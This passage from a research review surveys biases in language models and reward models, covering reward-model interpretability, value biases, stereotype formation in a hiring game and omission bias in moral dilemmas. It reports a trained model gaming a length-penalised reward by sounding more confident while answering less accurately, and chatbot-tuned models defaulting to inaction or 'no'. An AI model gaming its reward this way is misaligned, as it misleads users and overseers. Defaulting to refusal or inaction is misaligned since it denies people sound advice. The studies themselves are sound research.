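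The features don't capture everything. On average, they achieved 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance at predicting raters' choices.

### What the reward model gives credit for

The method of Movva and colleagues shows what raters chose, but not what a reward model learned from them. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM whose scores can be broken down into features. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle of a Llama 3 model, discarded the later layers, and made the score a weighted sum:

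score = Σ z_i × w_i

Here z_i measures how active feature i is, and w_i is a weight learned from human comparisons. If only two features are active, at 3 and 2, and their weights are 0.5 and −0.4, the score is 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7. A developer who thinks the second feature should not count can set its weight to zero, which raises the score to 1.5.

The weights show exactly how much each feature contributes, but the labels are guesses. GPT-4o labelled one feature with a positive weight as technical or analytical content. Two of its three example texts end in a boxed final answer, so the positive weight might partly reward the look of a worked solution. *SparseRM* (2025), another reward model built on autoencoder features, has the same limitation. When it judged truthfulness, four of its ten most prominent features had labels directly related to correctness, such as "WRONG, untrue remarks", and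 another was labelled "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling".

*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023) trained probes to estimate, from a fine-tuned assistant's activations, what feedback an answer would have received. Accurate estimates would not show that the assistant uses this information.

A useful next step would be to apply Movva and colleagues' method to the comparisons that trained SARM. A feature that strongly affects SARM's scores but hardly affects the raters' choices would be a good candidate for an error in the reward model.

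### A liking for familiar text

Psychologists have long known that people tend to like things that are familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters therefore favour typical text, and that this makes assistants repetitive. They model the score of an answer y as

r(y) = true quality + α × log P_base(y)

where P_base(y) is the probability that a base model gives to the answer, and a positive α means that raters prefer typical text. To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct and checked whether the more typical one got a higher rating for helpfulness. It tended to. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

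Putting this score into the training formula shows what happens when several answers are equally good:

new probability ∝ P_base(y)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose a base model tells three equally funny jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, γ is 5, and the trained assistant tells the first joke 92% of the time, the second 7% and the third 1%. The estimates of 0.57 and 0.65 can't be used directly in this formula, because the researchers measured typicality per word fragment, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

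It is also unclear how much of the preference is a bias. Clear writing may well be more typical, and a rater who finds the clearer of two equally correct answers more helpful isn't making a mistake. To separate bias from reasonable preference, researchers would need pairs of answers matched on clarity and completeness as well as correctness.

The researchers also found that much of the variety remains after training. An assistant asked to name a US state answered "California" 95% of the time. When they asked it for several answers with a probability for each, the probabilities were close to how often each state appears in a large body of web text. In creative writing, this kind of prompt made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse.

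Repetitive writing may come from training data as well as from raters' preferences. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes one study that attributed the loss of variety to training on preferences, and another that traced a stock story about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one model's post-training data, which the model may have copied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are too varied compared with the text they should match, so loss of variety is not inevitable.

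### Freedom and love

Raters compare only a tiny fraction of the answers a reward model may have to score. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) investigates what determines the other scores. Ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma, scored every word or word fragment in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

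Researchers compared how reward models built on Llama and Gemma ranked words for agency, such as "success" and "freedom", and words for communion, such as "love" and "family". Across 27 versions of a question about the best thing ever, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The Gemma-based models' ten top-scoring answers included an average of five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models. Both differences reversed when the question was about the *worst* thing ever. Some of the same researchers had earlier tested two reward models from one developer, trained on the same comparisons. The one built on Gemma gave its top scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Llama gave its top scores to variations of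 "Freedom".

The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the pretrained Gemma and Llama models gave to these words, before any training on ratings. The researchers then trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings for both. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Training on more comparisons reduced the gap between Llama and Gemma, and with about 100,000 or more it largely disappeared, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000. The gap was still large in a pair of reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because the training method was designed to preserve more of the original model.

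This is good evidence that reward models contain preferences that did not come from their raters. It may overstate how long those preferences last, because Christian and colleagues used LoRA, the lighter form of training that may also have increased the influence of pretraining in the swapped-data experiment. One-word answers are also an unusual test, because raters seldom choose between "love" and "freedom". Their comparisons may hardly affect those scores, which would then depend on what the reward model learned earlier. Raters probably have much more influence on matters they judge all the time, such as whether to use a list.

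### Whose opinions get high scores

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) examined which Americans' opinions reward models favour. Seven reward models scored the possible answers to 493 questions from public opinion surveys. Elle converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 groups, defined by characteristics such as age, income and religion.

The reward models' outputs best matched the views of people from the American South and people with less formal education. They also matched the views of people earning under $30,000 better than those of people at the political extremes. The ranking of groups was fairly consistent across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. Telling the models which group to represent did not remove the differences. The models favoured some stereotypes, but which ones differed between models. Elle also cites other work that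 found dialect bias in reward models.

The match with particular groups may come partly from how Elle converted the scores into percentages. If a reward model gives all the answers similar scores, its percentages will be nearly even and will most resemble those of the most divided group. People with strong political views tend to agree with one another, so such a model would match them badly even if it favoured no one. Comparing each group's answers with a perfectly even split would show how much of the ranking this explains. Elle also did not compare the models with the people who had rated their training data, so the results can't show whether those raters held these opinions.

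The training formula depends on the size of the gaps between reward scores as well as their order, so reward models that rank answers in the same order can produce different assistants, contrary to what Elle argues. With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.41 turns an even split between two answers into 98% for the higher-scoring one, while a gap of 0.04 turns it into only 60%. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) make the same point about reward models in general in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

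### Giving less weight to biased comparisons

If some of the raters' choices are errors, a reward model could learn less from those. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, add a weight w to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w(r_A − r_B)))

When w is close to zero, the formula predicts a coin toss whatever the scores are, so the comparison hardly affects them. A language model estimates the probability D that the rater's choice shows a cognitive bias, and the weight is

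w = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply the weight falls around it. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with a 20% chance of being biased gets a weight of 0.95, and one with an 80% chance gets 0.05.

The researchers tested this on a large set of questions about 29 cognitive biases, each with an unbiased answer and a biased one. They simulated raters who chose the biased answer half the time or more. The table shows how often a Mistral model then gave the unbiased answer, compared with 42.4% before this training:

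| Biased choices for every unbiased one | Ordinary training | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

In the second row, ordinary training amplified the bias. A quarter of the simulated choices were unbiased, but only 1.8% of the trained model's answers were.

The weights worked very well here, but their success depended on how accurately a language model detected each bias. For the 21 biases it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the weights raised the share of unbiased answers by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training. For the four it detected with less than 55% accuracy, they added at most 1 point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples per bias to find the biases that the detector usually got wrong, and reversed its outputs for those. With real raters' errors, the right answer isn't known, and a detector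 can have biases of its own, such as the preference for flattery that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in AI judges.

### When one bias replaces another

Most repairs target a single feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra comparisons in which the rejected answer had an exaggerated feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before this training, the models had favored lists about as much as people did and flattery somewhat less, so the repair overcorrected. The tests used a fixed set of answers, so they don't measure how an assistant would behave after training with the repaired models' scores.

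Lamparth and colleagues studied that next step. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with a reward model's scores, minus a penalty for length:

adjusted score = score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

With λ set to 4 or 8, the penalty shortened the answers as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right, while its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. According to the researchers, the model could no longer increase its reward by writing more, so it did so by sounding more confident.

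They also proved that tests on a fixed set of answers cannot distinguish a repair that works from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overcorrects. None of the 30 published repairs they reviewed reported enough evidence to rule out these failures. They recommend using the repaired scores to train an assistant or to pick the best of many answers, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together.

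A simpler explanation for at least part of the length result is that short answers leave less room for caveats and for working through a question, so they may sound more confident and be less accurate whatever led the model to write them. Researchers could check this by asking the original model for equally short answers. If those were just as overconfident, the cause would be brevity rather than a search for another way to get a higher score from the reward model.

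## Stereotypes about invented groups

Psychologists invented the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki for an experiment, so a language model is unlikely to have read stereotypes about them. The hiring game mentioned earlier uses these groups to test whether a model needs human prejudice in its training text to form a stereotype. Models that hire people from these groups soon start to reserve certain jobs for certain groups.

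### The hiring game

*Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted the game from studies of people. The player is a hiring consultant in a town whose residents come from four ancestral villages. In each of 40 rounds, a job comes up and one person from each village applies. The player picks one of them and earns a point if that person suits the job. The village is the only thing that distinguishes the applicants. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player doesn't know this.

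The 20 jobs fall into four categories. One contains lawyers and bankers, another doctors and professors, another receptionists and childcare aides, and another janitors and cashiers. To measure how far a player confines each group to particular categories, the researchers used entropy, which is high when hires are spread evenly and zero when they all fall in one category:

H = −Σ p_j log₂ p_j

segregation score = 2 − average of H over the four groups

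Here p_j is the share of a group's hires that fall in category j, and 2 is the entropy of an even spread over four categories. If each group has seven of its ten hires in one category and one in each of the others, H is about 1.36 and the score is 0.64. A score of 2 means that each group's hires all fall in a single category. Choosing at random would give roughly 0.2 to 0.3, because ten hires rarely divide evenly.

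Wu and colleagues tested 16 models (Yildirim counts 15) and compared them with 200 people who had played the same game. The models segregated the groups more than people did. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 1.83, which a player would get by putting about 39 of every 40 hires from each group in the same category.

### How a false stereotype forms

Suppose a player always hires from the group with the better record. The first Tufa hired as a doctor fails, and the first Aima succeeds:

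| Hired | Result | Tufa record | Aima record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tufa | fails | 0 of 1 | none |
| Aima | succeeds | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Aima | fails | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Aima | succeeds | 0 of 1 | 2 of 3 |

The Aima record can fall but never reach zero, because it includes a success. The Tufa record stays at zero after a single unlucky result because the player never hires another Tufa. After many rounds, the Aima record will be close to 90% and the Tufa record will still be 0%, although the two groups are equally good.

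A player in this game can form a stereotype without an early failure. The first hire succeeds nine times out of ten, and a player who sticks with what worked will never try the other groups. In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2021) had proposed this explanation for stereotypes in people. Researchers call the choice between trying something new and repeating what has worked the exploration–exploitation trade-off.

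Any way of choosing earns 36 points out of 40 on average, so the player loses nothing by repeating what worked, and a model that segregates the groups is not failing at the task. It still treats people differently because of their group, which is a social bias. But its choices don't show that it rates the other groups as worse, since it may avoid them only because trying them offers no advantage.

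Wu and colleagues tried to show that the models' beliefs were wrong too, using a version where each group really was best at one category. The groups' success rates in a category were 90%, 85%, 80% and 75%. Afterwards, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly named the best group 26.3% of the time, hardly better than guessing, and doubling the number of rounds didn't help. The researchers attribute this to too little exploration, but even a player who explored perfectly would have done badly, because 40 rounds split evenly give only two or three results for each group in each category, too few to tell 90% from 75%.

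### Newer models segregate more

Within a model family, newer and larger versions generally segregated the groups more, even though newer models tend to do better on BBQ and similar tests of bias in single answers. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw more precise conclusions from past results, while weaker models might choose more or less at random.

The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning explains the result for o3, which is a reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons at length, scored 1.41, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.79 when it had to answer directly. All these models are at least a generation old, so the trend may not have continued.

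The effect also appeared in tasks other than hiring, where the models had no points to earn. Five of the models played a placement officer sending refugees to Canadian cities and an officer assigning conscripts to military camps. Their average scores were 1.13 in the refugee task and 1.26 in the conscript task.

### What reduced the segregation

Under this mechanism, a player should explore more when most hires fail, because no group builds up a good record. When the researchers lowered the chance of success to 10%, segregation fell, especially when the models reasoned before answering. Llama 4 Maverick's segregation score was 1.23 with direct answers and 0.31 with reasoning. But employers can't make their jobs harder in order to reduce segregation. With more realistic success rates, from 6% to 87% depending on the job, GPT-4o's score rose back to 0.82 with direct answers and 0.60 with reasoning.

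Giving the models more information about each person also helped. In the refugee version, these details lowered the score by the following amounts on average:

| Details added | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Age | 0.43 |
| Education | 0.59 |
| Age and education | 0.70 |
| Hair colour | 0.25 |
| Tattoo shape | 0.44 |
| Hair colour and tattoo shape | 0.42 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that relevant details help more than irrelevant ones. Education did, but the shape of a person's tattoo helped as much as their age. Part of the improvement may come from giving the models more patterns to follow, which would spread out their choices whether or not the patterns made sense.

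Asking for fairness had less effect. The researchers tried telling the models to be fair, giving them a system prompt that listed equality among their values, and describing the town as one that valued diversity. These prompts sometimes reduced segregation, but not by nearly as much as paying for variety. In that version, each hire earned a bonus of

1 / (1 + number of earlier hires from the same group in that job category)

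The models were offered a bonus of one point for the first Aima in a category, half a point for the second, and a tenth of a point for the tenth. With this bonus, almost all of them spread the groups more evenly than random choice would, and more evenly than people offered the same bonus, but Gemini remained biased.

This shows that the models can spread their hires when rewarded for it. It doesn't show that too little exploration caused the original segregation, because the bonus directly rewards an even spread and would work on a model that segregated for any other reason. The bonus also lowered the number of successful hires when Wu and colleagues gave each group a real advantage in one category.

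### Does the habit come from text?

The particular stereotypes almost certainly formed during the game. To check this, the researchers asked the models for single hires with no feedback, then pooled 400 for each model and type of prompt. The scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.23. Chance would give about 0.02 for 400 evenly divided hires, so a few models may have started with slight preferences, but these were tiny compared with the segregation that followed.

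The jobs each invented group got also changed from run to run. When the researchers replaced the invented groups with white, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, and used jobs that Americans associate with those groups, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash segregated them about as strongly, but each group tended to get the same jobs every time. The models seem to have had those stereotypes already, as they may have in the résumé audits, whereas the stereotypes about the Tufa depended on chance early in each run.

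The habit of sorting people by group is harder to explain. Each job comes up only about twice in 40 rounds, so a model can't segregate whole categories unless it applies what it learned about a doctor to professors and teachers. The prompt gives a hint by listing the jobs by category, but models learn which jobs are alike largely from their training text. That text also contains many claims that ancestry predicts what people are good at. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) found "us versus them" biases in language models and concluded that models can learn them from their training data. The models may also have been trained on reports of the earlier experiments with people, though that would not easily explain the results for refugees and conscripts.

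However, a player can learn from the game's feedback only by learning about the villages. A simple program that always picked the better record would produce segregation without any training on text. Similarly, the task itself accounted for much of the human pattern in the memory curve that Salvatore and colleagues produced with random lists of nouns. *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025) also attributes stereotypes among interacting AI agents to their interactions as well as their training data.

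A good way to separate the explanations would be to replace the four villages in the game with four brands of machine. If the models segregated machines as much as people, they would have a general tendency to explore too little. If they segregated people more, something they had learned about people would be adding to that tendency.

Wu and colleagues studied the models' choices and not their activations, but several of the models have public weights, so researchers could use activation patching to test the same question. They could take a run in which the first Tufa doctor failed, replace the activations for that result with those from a run in which the doctor succeeded, and see which components change the next choice. They could then ablate features for ethnicity or ancestry. If that reduced segregation by village but not by brand of machine, and ablating random features reduced neither,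 it would be strong evidence that the models use what they have learned about human groups. If the same components carried the early results in both games and ablating the ethnicity or ancestry features made no difference, the segregation would look like ordinary learning from rewards.

### Inaction and "no" in moral dilemmas

Post-training is another possible source of biases that models did not copy from text. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on dilemmas such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. The models showed a stronger omission bias than people did, meaning a preference for doing nothing even when acting would have better results. Unlike people, the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded.

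404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the second bias with a scenario in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. Someone who answers "no" to both "Do you leave the call to help?" and "Do you stay on the call rather than help?" has given opposite advice about the same situation.

The first study used 22 problems and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than people on the nine problems that set self-interest against the common good. Two further studies, with 474 and 491 participants, found both biases again, including in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

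Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that the version tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly, while the base model and Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments, did not.

The comparison with the base model is weak evidence by itself, because random answers can hide a bias, as they may have in Sun and colleagues' tests of racial associations. Centaur's results are much stronger evidence, because it had learned to answer questions like a participant in an experiment and still didn't show the biases. So something specific to the chatbot training probably caused the biases, at least in Llama.

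That doesn't mean human raters prefer "no". Chatbots are trained on example answers and the developer's own rules as well as ratings, and a model that learns to be careful about risky requests might also apply that caution to questions where "no" is not the careful answer.

### Separating inaction from the word "no"

Later work has tested more models, but it can be hard to tell the two biases apart. For *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote 218 dilemmas in two versions each. In one version of a dilemma about a badly injured deer, a friend can put it down and is waiting for your go-ahead. In the other, the friend is about to do it, and you can stop them. Answering "no" means doing nothing in both versions, although the deer suffers in the first and dies quickly in the second.

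Thirteen models answered "no" to both versions in 6% to 55% of the dilemmas. These rates would be lower for ordinary dilemmas, because the researchers chose dilemmas that divided a panel of simulated philosophers. Since "no" always meant inaction, the test can't show whether a model prefers doing nothing or prefers the word "no". Adding a question such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", where doing nothing requires a "yes", would distinguish these preferences.

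Lee and colleagues also tried four prompts on eight of the models:

| Prompt | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a moral principle first | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Argue against a first answer | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Imagine the reverse situation | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

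Thinking step by step halved the share of double "no" answers, but about half of that drop came from models switching to a double "yes". Asking models to challenge their first answer made the results worse.

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated the effect of the words "yes" and "no" from other influences in ten newer models. The score is how often a model supports a course of action when that means answering "yes", minus how often it supports the same action when that means answering "no". Rates of 5% and 95% give 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90, a very strong bias towards "no". Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91. Huang varied which option came first and attributed −0.70 of this to the word itself and −0.21 to its position. With reasoning, the total moved 0.70 closer to zero.

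Some of the newest models have the opposite bias. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased when the answers were "yes" and "no", with a score of −0.08. When Huang replaced these with neutral labels such as A and B, and balanced their order and meaning, the model favoured whichever option affirmed the question, with a score of +0.42. It tended to agree both that it approved of an action and that it opposed it. Chatbots therefore do not always prefer "no", and neither bias looks like a simple copy of human judgement.

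When the models stated their decisions in their own words, these agreed well with their separate ratings of how acceptable each action was, with a typical correlation of 0.87. So much of the bias seems to arise when a model has to turn a judgement into a one-word answer.
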